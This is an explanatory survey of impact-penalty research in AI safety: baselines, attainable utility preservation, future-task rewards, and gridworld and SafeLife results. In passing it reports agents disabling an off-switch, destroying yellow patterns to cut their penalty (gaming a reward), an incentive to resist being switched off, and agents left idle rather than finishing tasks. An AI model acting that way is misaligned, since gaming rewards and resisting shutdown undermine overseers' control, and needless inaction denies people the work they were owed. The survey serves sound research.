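The stepwise baseline removes both problems but makes passivity attractive. If the agent takes the null action, the actual and baseline states are the same, so the deviation is zero. In AUP, PENALTY(s, ∅) is the sum of |Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, which is zero for any set of auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues list as an advantage that their baseline "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty".

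The other baselines treat idleness differently:

| Baseline | Penalty for the null action |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A penalty whenever the world has changed by itself |
| Inaction | None if the agent has never acted; otherwise a penalty for as long as its earlier effects last |
| Stepwise inaction | Always none |

An agent with a stepwise baseline can therefore avoid every penalty by never acting, as it can under a plain action cost, and the same break-even calculation applies. The impact penalty's one advantage over the action cost is that it penalizes harmful actions more than harmless ones. There may be a range of λ in which the robot still sets off but walks around the vase instead of through it. The width of that range depends on the task.

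### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from a simpler idea of why side effects matter. After the current task, people may want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it has broken the vase, it can no longer put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for still being able to do future tasks:

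r_aux(s) = λ · D(s) · Σ F(i)Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability of future task i, in which the agent must reach a particular goal state. Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to reach that goal from s, and 0 if the goal is unreachable from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then. In the experiments, every possible goal state is equally likely.

In this basic form, the extra reward encourages interference, because future tasks might need the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues say the extra reward creates an *interference incentive* if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more of it than the *baseline policy*, which represents the default course of events.

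The paper's simplest example has two states, which could represent food before and after a person eats it. The baseline policy lets the person eat, while interfering keeps the food uneaten. At γ = 0.95, the agent earns more by interfering whenever a future task that needs the food is more than one-twentieth as likely as one that needs the empty plate.

To remove the incentive, they add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if the reference agent could do it too. When nothing is random, the value of the task becomes

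Vᵢ = min(γⁿ, γᵐ),

where m is the number of steps the reference agent would need. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the real agent has taken the sushi, so it could do a task with the sushi in two steps. On its own, that ability would be worth 0.81. But the reference agent let the person eat, so its value is 0 and the real agent gains nothing from taking the food. If the task needs a vase that the reference agent could reach in two steps and the real agent has broken, the real agent loses 0.81.

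Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in environments without randomness, no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy. In these environments, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability. If the baseline policy is to do nothing, the agent is therefore passive by default, by design, and has a reason to act only if the task reward makes up for any extra reward it gives up.

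Chance events complicate the comparison. Suppose a person walking through the room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person when that would happen, but it also shouldn't break the vase in the other 90% of cases. A comparison with the average outcome wouldn't distinguish between these cases. The reference agent would have to face exactly the same chance events as the real one, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to arrange that outside a simulation.

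They tested the method on the Sushi environment, on grids with a vase or a box in the way, and on a puzzle in which the agent collects two coins and can get two boxes stuck. The figures are average numbers of interferences or side effects per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Coins: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
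| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could handle the puzzle, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the extra reward. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight on the extra reward that still let the agent collect its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the neural network. That rule excludes any weight that would make the agent stop doing the task, so the results can't show how easily the method causes inaction.

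### When undoing an effect is useful

The future-task method compares the present with inaction since the start of the episode, which brings back offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues did this deliberately, because agents should sometimes undo what they have done. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow over a vase if the door stays open. With a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, and once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it. The future-task method instead uses a baseline in which the agent never left home, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

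The agent should close the door again, because opening it was only a means to an end, but it should not undo the rescue of the vase, which was the point of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to make this distinction, by rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. An agent that put the vase back on the belt would then stop receiving this reward.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to outweigh other damage. Many tasks have no single state that counts as complete. And an agent that earns reward for as long as the task stays complete has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

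In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. The agent could then close a door it had just opened, but would have no reason to reverse something it did long ago. They consider old changes more dangerous to reverse, since people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

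### Recent definitions

Newer proposals mostly keep the comparison with a null action and change what they compare. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, use a version of AUP that penalises only losses:

(1/N) Σ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|,

where N is the number of auxiliary goals. They tested it in grids where a person is trapped in a vat and the agent can free them only by smashing it. In one grid the vat stood on the shortest route to the goal, so an agent with no penalty smashed it anyway and freed the person 99% of the time. With the penalty, that fell to 0.3%. Tong and colleagues therefore add a reward for improving the other person's situation, estimated from the same auxiliary goals, and with both terms the agent rescued the person in more than 99% of episodes.

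*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world, and makes low impact one of five separate objectives in a fixed order of priority.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with any numerical scores. Their penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

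where each qᵢ is the score from one overseer, such as a smaller language model that reviews changes to computer code. The baseline action a₀ can be to do nothing, to defer to someone else or to take whichever action does least harm by some known measure. The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action. Suppose making no change is worth 0 to the agent and a proposed change is worth 10. If two overseers score the change 3 points and 1 point away from making no change, Δ is 4, and the agent makes the change only if λ is below 2.5. Overman and Bayati prove that, under mild conditions, there is a value of λ above which the agent always picks the baseline action. They rely on this as a safety guarantee, and adjust λ while the agent is running instead of fixing it in advance.

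Such penalties are still unusual for language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked for these agents' side effects during evaluation, for example by simulating risky tools, and have less often penalised side effects in training.

Doing nothing can also be a baseline for performance rather than impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) judges how well an agent performs against a baseline value, and compares this value with the baselines used in side-effects research to measure how much an agent changes its environment.

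## Do agents trained with impact penalties still finish their tasks?

An impact penalty works only if some penalty weight makes the agent avoid damage and still finish its task. Such a weight may not exist, depending on how the impact of a harmful shortcut compares with the impact of doing the task without the shortcut.

### Two routes to a goal

Suppose a robot can reach a goal by two routes. The short route takes four steps and is worth 1.0, but the robot breaks a vase on the way, which adds an impact of 0.5. The long route takes six steps, leaves the vase alone and is worth 0.9. Every step on either route also has a small unavoidable impact u, perhaps because it takes the robot further from other places it could go. With a penalty weight of λ, the returns are:

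- short route: 1.0 − λ(0.5 + 4u)
- long route: 0.9 − 6λu
- standing still: 0

At u = 0.02, the short route returns 1.0 − 0.58λ and the long route returns 0.9 − 0.12λ. The long route is better than the short one when λ is above about 0.22, and better than standing still when λ is below 7.5. The robot therefore walks round the vase for any λ between those values, which gives the designer a roughly thirtyfold range to choose from.

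At u = 0.2, the short route returns 1.0 − 1.3λ and the long route returns 0.9 − 1.2λ. The long route would overtake the short one at λ = 1, but by then both are worse than standing still. The robot therefore breaks the vase until λ reaches about 0.77, and does nothing above that.

| Unavoidable impact per step, u | Weights that give the safe route |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.22 to 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 to 1.5 |
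| 0.15 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 0.2 | None |

The range closes at u = 0.1875, where all three options tie at λ = 0.8.

Armstrong and Levinstein feared that lowering the weight would take the robot straight from idleness to danger. In this example, that depends on u. As the weight falls, the idle robot first switches to the safe route if u = 0.02, but to breaking the vase if u = 0.2. Changing the weight can't fix this, but a better measure of impact might, if it gave harmless steps a smaller share of the total.

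### Attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, in five small gridworlds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of them and for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt in the fifth. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. Each gridworld had one possible side effect, which carried a hidden deduction of 2.

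An agent scored 1 for finishing its task without the side effect, 0 for doing nothing, and −1 for finishing with the side effect. An average of 0 could therefore come from an idle agent, or from one that always finished but caused the side effect half the time. Turner and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by also counting each outcome separately.

They compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with several penalised ones. One of these, "model-free" AUP, learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead for side effects. The others planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld:

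| Agent | Crate kept out of the corner | Pacing person not bumped | Off-switch left alone | Vase rescued for good | Pallet not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
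| AUP, penalty for losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In every column except the off-switch one, "yes" means that the agent also earned its task reward, so these agents were not safe merely because they were idle. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished.

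These results use a penalty weight (λ) of 0.67, except for relative reachability, which used 0.2. Turner and colleagues also varied λ for the model-free agent. In the gridworld with the crate, the agent caused the side effects again when λ was small. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any gridworld that had one.

The upper limit follows from the formula for AUP. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so all the auxiliary values drop to zero. PENALTY then equals the sum of the values the agent would have had by doing nothing, which is exactly SCALE. The ratio of the two is 1, and the reward for reaching the goal is

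1 − λ.

At λ = 0.67, reaching the goal is worth only 0.33 to the agent, and above λ = 1 its value is negative. Staying away from the goal is then optimal, so the inaction results from a mis-set reward. Finishing the task ends the episode, which the formula treats as a complete loss of ability. Much of the penalty comes from this rather than from any effect on crates or people.

Discounting narrows the safe range further, because even a harmless step can have an impact of 1 − γ, which corresponds to u in the two-route example. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.67, an agent penalized for this impact on every step before the last should stay put if the goal is five steps away. At γ = 0.996, the default value used by Turner and colleagues, it should still head for the goal from 20 steps away.

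The model-free agent and the one with the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone when λ was above 1, but at those weights the goal had no positive value for them, so they had nothing to gain by staying on. Turner and colleagues write that AUP seems to "naturally incentivize passivity". They mean this as praise, because an agent that accepts being switched off is easier to correct, but passivity is a fault when the agent should finish its task.

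They suggest that designers can start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent becomes effective. That worked in these gridworlds, where a safe range of weights lay just below 1. Krakovna and colleagues report only the best of eight weights for each test, so we can't tell how wide the range is for their penalties.

### A larger test: SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a 26 × 26 grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three are. Removing one living cell can therefore make a whole pattern collapse or spread.

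The agent can move and add or remove cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it creates on a blue goal square, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for leaving through the exit. It loses those points if a goal pattern falls apart or a red cell returns. The exit opens only when the agent has completed half of its task.

Green patterns carry no reward, but they are often in the way and break easily. Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have remained if the agent had done nothing, so a score of 0 means no damage. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

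The four main tasks are creating patterns and removing them, each with and without spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and subtracted λ from the reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. They exempted the goals and the agent's own square, and gave back the subtracted reward if the agent restored a cell. They also raised λ gradually during training, much as designers of walking robots do with effort penalties.

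At λ = 1, the penalty for accidentally changing one cell cancels the reward for removing a red cell. An agent that still makes many mistakes may lose more reward than it gains, even when a careful agent could get a good return.

### Slower and partial work on still levels

Without spawners, nothing on the board changes until the agent interferes. The agents then played 100 test levels ten times each, with a limit of about 1,000 steps:

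| Task | λ | Share of task done | Average steps | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 0 | 48% | 499 | 0.35 |
| | 0.5 | 48% | 569 | 0.33 |
| | 1.0 | 42% | 773 | 0.21 |
| | 1.5 | 26% | 980 | 0.13 |
| | 2.0 | 27% | 978 | 0.13 |
| Removal | 0 | 76% | 69 | 0.27 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 87 | 0.21 |
| | 1.0 | 70% | 153 | 0.19 |
| | 1.5 | 49% | 566 | 0.12 |
| | 2.0 | 53% | 562 | 0.10 |

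At λ = 1, the agents mostly worked more slowly. The removal agent completed 70% of its task instead of 76%, took more than twice as long, and caused about 30% less damage. Wainwright and Eckersley consider this weight a good compromise, although they say the agents' safety is still quite poor.

They add that at larger weights the agents tend towards inaction and never complete their goals. The averages suggest a milder effect, since even at λ = 2 the creation agent did about a quarter of its task and the removal agent about half. Many episodes ran to the time limit, but the exit stays shut until the task is half done, so an agent can be stuck in a level without being passive. Wainwright and Eckersley interpret such episodes as a sign that the agent is either too conservative or too inept.

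The results for each weight come from a single trained agent, so small differences, such as the slight improvement in removal between λ = 1.5 and λ = 2, may be due to chance.

### More damage on changing levels

Spawners change the board whatever the agent does, and a penalty based on the starting state applies to those changes too:

| Task with spawners | λ | Share of task done | Average steps | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
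|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 0 | 48% | 867 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 39% | 999 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 996 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 1,001 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Removal | 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The yellow patterns are random, so their damage score is about 0.1 even if the agent never touches them. At λ = 0.5, the removal agent completed nearly as much of its task as the unpenalised agent, but it stayed in the level more than seven times as long and raised the yellow damage to 0.91. Each new yellow cell differed from the starting state, so the agent could reduce its penalty by destroying the yellow patterns. Krakovna and colleagues' agents took the sushi off the belt for the same reason.

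During training, an agent that reached the exit went on to a new level, where the spawners soon produced more changes that it was penalized for. Wainwright and Eckersley report that these early penalties also discouraged agents from leaving to start new episodes, and that the randomness of the penalty obscured the reward for the task.

At λ = 1.5, both agents completed very little of their tasks, but only the removal agent came close to complete inaction. It did 1% of its task and left both kinds of pattern almost as they would have been without it, though it may still have walked about. The creation agent did 3% of its task but raised the damage to the yellow patterns to 0.27, so it was still acting.

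SafeLife also has a navigation task, in which the agent only has to find the exit. It can pass through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon repair themselves:

| λ | Levels completed | Average steps | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 473 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 968 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 980 | 0.75 |

A penalty weight of just 0.1 nearly eliminated task completion without making the agents any safer. The agents must still have been moving, since they damaged the green patterns at least as much as agents trained without the penalty. Even without a penalty, the agent had trouble finishing tasks because it had no memory and easily got caught in loops when it met an obstacle.

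### A later sweep over the penalty weight

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes further SafeLife experiments with many more weights. For the creation task with spawners, it combines the results into one score:

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × side effects.

Every trained agent scored below 0, the score of an agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps. Some earned a moderately high reward and others caused few side effects, but none did both.

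That result depends heavily on the formula. If reward and side effects both run from 0 to 1, an agent that does half its task and uses all its time earns 37.5 points, and it loses them all once the side effects reach about 0.19. The idle agent really did better than these trained agents only if the green patterns are worth that much, and even then a more skilful agent might have beaten it. According to the article, a safe agent may have to leave this task half done.

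On the removal task with spawners, the agents scored well at low weights, and the exact value made little difference. At about λ = 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to almost nothing. The article reports no weight that gave a good compromise, because safety improved only after performance had fallen. The two-route robot behaves similarly at u = 0.2, going from breaking the vase to doing nothing as the weight increases.

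In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, an agent with a penalty weight of 0.5 still completed 70% of the same task. A weight that works in one set-up may therefore stop the agent from doing the task in another, even when the task has the same name.

Weights & Biases varied the penalty weight and the discount factor γ for navigation. Raising γ, which should help an agent value a distant exit, made little difference to the overall score. The penalty weight had a much larger effect. Larger weights tended to reduce side effects, but these remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to choose the yellow route over the green one.

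A high discount factor (γ) can cause inaction on the creation tasks even without a penalty. An inexperienced agent often destroys a pattern soon after making it, which gains 3 points and then loses them. If the loss comes ten steps later, the gain and loss together are worth 3 × (1 − γ¹⁰), or about 0.79 points at γ = 0.97 but only 0.03 at γ = 0.999. With a high γ, the agent therefore has almost no reason to create the pattern, so the experimenters kept γ at 0.97 for creation. When a SafeLife agent is idle, the discount factor is worth checking as well as the penalty.

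### Does a better measure of impact help?

Most of these failures involve a penalty that treats every changed cell alike. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a different penalty, AUP, in SafeLife.

The gridworld version of AUP needed several auxiliary goals and a table of values for every state, and such a table is impossible in a game with billions of states. The new version used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could obtain, and used the predictions to calculate its penalty for the rest of training. The penalty weight rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

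In principle, AUP penalises reversible actions lightly. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get between two states in at most k steps in either direction, the value of any auxiliary goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.97, this limit is 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step and 33 for an irreversible change. A penalty on changed cells is the same for pushing a crate aside as for destroying a green cell, even if the agent could easily push the crate back. AUP can therefore keep the unavoidable impact u low compared with the impact of real damage, which should widen the range of usable weights.

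Turner and colleagues compared it with agents trained by PPO without a penalty. Most agents trained for five million steps, and the results are averages over several sets of eight levels and several random seeds:

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy creation | Higher than without a penalty | 28% | – |
| Easy removal | About the same | About 75% | – |
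| Harder creation, with more green cells | Lower | 63% | About 780 steps instead of 472 |
| Creation with spawners | 111% of the reward without a penalty | 39% | 67% as long |

AUP did worst on the harder creation task. The penalised agent still acted, but it completed less of the task, earned less reward than the unpenalised agent and took about 65% longer, despite an extra million training steps. On creation with spawners, the penalised agent earned more reward than the unpenalised one, finished sooner and disturbed less than half as many green cells.

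For comparison, Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with the crude penalty on changed cells. On the levels without spawners, it was often safer than AUP but consistently earned less reward. On the levels with spawners, it usually earned no reward at all. They describe it as wandering erratically, so this agent also failed without being idle.

A penalty can raise the task reward only if the agent's policy falls short of the best possible, and these agents' policies fell far short. The agents learned faster once the penalty applied, so Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have guided learning, as reward shaping does. They don't test this explanation separately.

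The results also have limits. The researchers evaluated the agents on their training levels and chose the settings on the easy creation task. AUP with its one-number summary tended to earn less reward when trained on more levels. A 16-number summary did better when every episode took place on a new level. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, which surprised the researchers because the small gridworlds had needed about five.

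### When the AUP agent stopped moving

On easy creation, Turner and colleagues also varied the final penalty weight. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward while causing just over half the side effects. At 0.5, it became more conservative. They also tried 1 and 5, and report that the agent eventually stopped moving entirely as the weight rose past 0.5, which is the clearest case of complete inaction in the SafeLife experiments.

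Turner and colleagues attribute the inaction to the timing of the penalty. If the penalty grows too large before the agent can adapt its policy, the agent takes the null action to escape it. On this account, the inaction comes from failed learning, and raising the penalty more gradually would prevent it.

However, standing still could also be the optimal policy at a weight of 5, as it was above λ = 1 in the gridworlds, and then a gentler schedule would not help. The researchers do not report whether the agent trained at 0.1, which does its task well, would still earn a positive total reward under a weight of 5. A positive total would point to failed learning, but a negative one would be inconclusive because a more careful policy might still earn a positive total.

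### Few recent tests

Researchers have published few tests of this kind in 2025 and 2026. In the most relevant one, by Tong and colleagues, an AUP-style penalty used alone almost entirely stopped an agent from smashing a vat to free the person inside. It is less clear whether the agent was otherwise idle, because the results for this version cover vats and rescues but not how often the agent reached its own goal.

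The version with an added reward for helping people did reach its goal in all six test grids. In one, it took a longer route to free the person without smashing an empty vat nearby, which is the kind of delay a designer would want.

Tong and colleagues also varied the weights between 1 and 20 and found little difference in most grids. At a weight of 1, the penalty was too weak to stop the agent from smashing vats as a shortcut. But in most of these tests they raised the reward for helping along with the penalty, so the results can't show when a growing penalty on its own would stop the agent from finishing its task.

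Other recent work addresses related questions. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the gridworld where a box blocks the way. The safe detour earns a visible reward of 43 and the harmful shortcut earns 45, so a small impact penalty would be enough to make the detour the better choice. But the agents in this study learn from warnings of danger instead of a penalty. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that recent evaluations of language-model agents focus on the side effects of tool calls that change something.

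Overman and Bayati warn that too much conservatism "paralyzes the agent", so their method adjusts the penalty weight while the agent is in use, lowering it after safe actions and raising it after harmful ones. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agents' reward.

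## Is doing nothing a safe standard of comparison?

An impact penalty usually compares the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This separates the agent's own effects from changes that would have happened anyway, and it gives the agent a harmless option to fall back on. Doing nothing serves both purposes for a cleaning robot, because at worst the room stays dirty.

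Researchers disagree about whether a baseline must be safe. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) and the discussion below it, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika, treats the baseline as a description of what happens by default, not of what should happen. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to also be a safe policy, one that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. The null action satisfies both views only if nothing bad happens when the agent stops.

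### Letting go of the wheel

Doing nothing can be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline has this problem throughout the drive, because it compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. The inaction baseline, which assumes the agent never acted, has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that takes a series of actions and that an agent can't safely abandon halfway.

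Krakovna and colleagues noticed an odd consequence of using inaction as the baseline. An agent driving on a winding road incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because if it had done nothing, the car would have crashed and spilled the coffee anyway.

The rollout formula can remove most of the penalty for a side effect. Let V be 1 while the coffee is in its cup and 0 afterwards, with γ = 0.99. In a parked car, the cup would stay full if the agent did nothing, so spilling the coffee incurs a penalty of 1. On a bend where the car would crash after three steps if the agent did nothing, the cup would stay full only until the crash. Its rollout value is 1 − 0.99³, so spilling the coffee incurs a penalty of only about 0.03. The penalty for destroying anything else that the crash would destroy shrinks in the same way.

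Here the bad baseline makes the penalty too weak, so the agent has no extra reason to be idle. A penalty on gains as well as losses can instead encourage inaction. Suppose an attainable utility preservation (AUP) agent compares steering with a single null action, which crashes the car and cuts the total value of the agent's auxiliary goals from 10 to 1. Steering then differs from the baseline by 9, and dividing by the baseline value of 1 leaves 9. At λ = 0.67, the agent loses about 6 points each time it steers and none when it takes the null action. The optimal policy is therefore to crash unless the task reward outweighs the penalty for steering.

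The result depends on how long a step lasts. If it lasts a tenth of a second and the car can easily recover, the two values are nearly equal and the penalty is small.

Krakovna's 2020 post describes a car that causes harm when the agent does nothing. The agent must drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian on the crossing. Once the car is moving, the null action keeps it at a constant speed. When the agent first accelerates, an inaction rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, so the agent incurs the penalty then. By the time the car nears the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on incurs no further penalty and braking probably would. In the inaction baseline, the car never sets off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

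It's also unclear what "nothing" means outside a simulation, as Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021). Krakovna and colleagues define the null action as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In a car, switching the agent off could leave the wheel free, hold it at its last angle or trigger an emergency brake. A walking robot stays upright if its joints hold their last positions but falls if the torque is cut. Engineers can therefore make the null action safer by changing what the machine does when its controller stops.

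### When small differences grow

Lindner and colleagues' argument about sensitive systems is their most direct reason to expect passive agents. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny disturbance grows until the whole state is different. Suppose a robot's movement changes the air by one part in a million and the difference doubles every day. After 20 days the difference has grown about a million times, and the weather no longer resembles the weather in the baseline.

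If the impact measure runs from 0 to 1, almost anything the robot does eventually scores 1, and only the null action scores 0. Almost every action therefore gets the same penalty. Suppose a careful delivery is worth 0.9 and a harmful shortcut 1.0. With a penalty weight of λ, they are worth 0.9 − λ and 1.0 − λ. The robot takes the shortcut if λ is below 1 and does nothing if λ is above 1, so no weight makes it choose the careful delivery.

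Lindner and colleagues limit the claim to environments that are sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many tasks. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have unpredictable consequences, a penalty on them barely interferes with normal work. They also expect the problem to get worse as agents improve, because an agent that can trace the detailed consequences of each step will find more differences from doing nothing. Describing the world in coarser terms helps only partly, since a storm shows up even in a coarse description.

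A more promising remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. Suppose a storm has a 20% chance of hitting a town next month if the robot does nothing. Walking across a field changes which storms form but not how likely they are, while deliberately seeding clouds raises the chance to 90%. If the weather in the two futures is otherwise unrelated, the scores are:

| Action | Chance that the two futures differ | Change in probability |
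|---|---|---|
| Walking across a field | 0.32 | 0 |
| Seeding clouds | 0.74 | 0.70 |

A penalty based on comparing single futures is nearly half as large for a walk as for causing a storm, while one based on comparing probabilities is zero for the walk. Armstrong and Levinstein's original measure already used probabilities, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method that used them in the way they propose.

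This remedy has two weaknesses. An agent that could predict the weather perfectly would assign every storm a probability of 0 or 1, so it would again be comparing single futures unless the designer made it average over things it already knew. Averaging also obscures who caused what, the same problem that chance events posed for the future-task method.

The argument about sensitive systems is theoretical, and Lindner and colleagues don't test it. One result suggests that a changing world doesn't always paralyse an agent. On SafeLife levels where new patterns kept appearing at random, the AUP agent earned more reward than the agent with no penalty. AUP may have avoided paralysis because it compares expected values, which already average over chance events.

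### The chemical plant

Lindner and colleagues also describe an AI system that controls a chemical plant. It receives a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant is shut. Several reactions make the same product, and their waste ranges from harmless oxygen to poisons.

To see why no penalty weight solves the problem, suppose two reactions each earn 10 points an hour. Reaction A releases 2 tonnes of mostly toxic waste and reaction B releases 5 tonnes of oxygen:

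| Choice | Return with a penalty on all waste | Return with a penalty on toxic waste only |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction A | 10 − 2λ | About 10 − 2λ |
| Reaction B | 10 − 5λ | 10 |
| Plant shut | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty applies to all waste, the agent never runs the harmless reaction. It runs reaction A if the penalty weight is positive but below 5, and shuts down the plant if the weight is above 5.

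Lindner and colleagues share Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that lowering λ may take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In this plant, lowering it even in tiny steps wouldn't help, because no weight is both safe and useful. The designer has to tell the agent which waste is harmful, and then any positive weight makes it choose reaction B.

The agent may also discover an unexpected benefit, such as a free way to capture carbon dioxide. Lindner and colleagues point out that an impact penalty would discourage it from using the method, even though the world would be better off. A penalty that counts only losses might not discourage this, if the designer has chosen a measure that doesn't count cleaner air as a loss.

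The plant stands idle only if the designer raises λ high enough to stop the poison. At lower values of λ, the agent is active and dangerous, so the example doesn't show that penalised agents are generally passive.

### Which effects should the agent undo?

An agent sometimes does too little because it has no reason to clean up after itself. Under the stepwise baseline, for example, the shopping agent leaves the front door open. Lindner and colleagues conclude from this case that, in general, an agent should be free to undo the effects of steps towards its goal, but not the consequences of reaching it.

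The rule is hard to apply when a task has many consequences. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna mentioned a test case from the interviewer, Daniel Filan, in which an agent builds a nuclear power station and causes pollution. The agent should clean up the pollution but leave the electricity on. Filan raised the harder case of an agent that finds a cure for cancer. The patients it saves would have died in the inaction baseline, so each survivor counts as a departure from it. Krakovna agreed that designers would struggle to list all the good effects of a cure, and had no good answer.

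The inaction baseline can make an agent do too much after it finishes its task, such as working to reverse a cure it produced, while the stepwise baseline can make it do too little.

### Can a penalty be safe, useful and free of human values?

To fix the chemical plant, the designer had to know what is poisonous to people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already raised the general problem in a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner introduced AUP. Shah's main criticism was that an AUP agent might not be able to do anything useful. More broadly, Shah thought it hard for any impact measure to meet three conditions together:

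- It doesn't depend on human values.
- It prevents every catastrophic plan.
- It still lets the agent do some useful things.

Shah's example is a fixed penalty of 1.01 for every departure from doing nothing. If the reward for a task is at most 1 and the reward for doing nothing is 0, even a perfect performance scores −0.01, so the agent never acts. This penalty requires no knowledge of human values and prevents every catastrophe the agent could cause by acting. According to Shah, it also meets every requirement Turner had proposed for a good measure except being a "natural kind", which means, roughly, that it should match an intuitive concept.

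Stuart Armstrong's example, which Krakovna retells on AXRP, helps explain why the three conditions conflict. A robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, losing it may matter a great deal. A measure that doesn't account for human values has to treat the two spills alike. It must either forbid both, which blocks harmless actions, or allow both, which permits some harm.

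Naiff and Goel give a more extreme case, also from Armstrong. An AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

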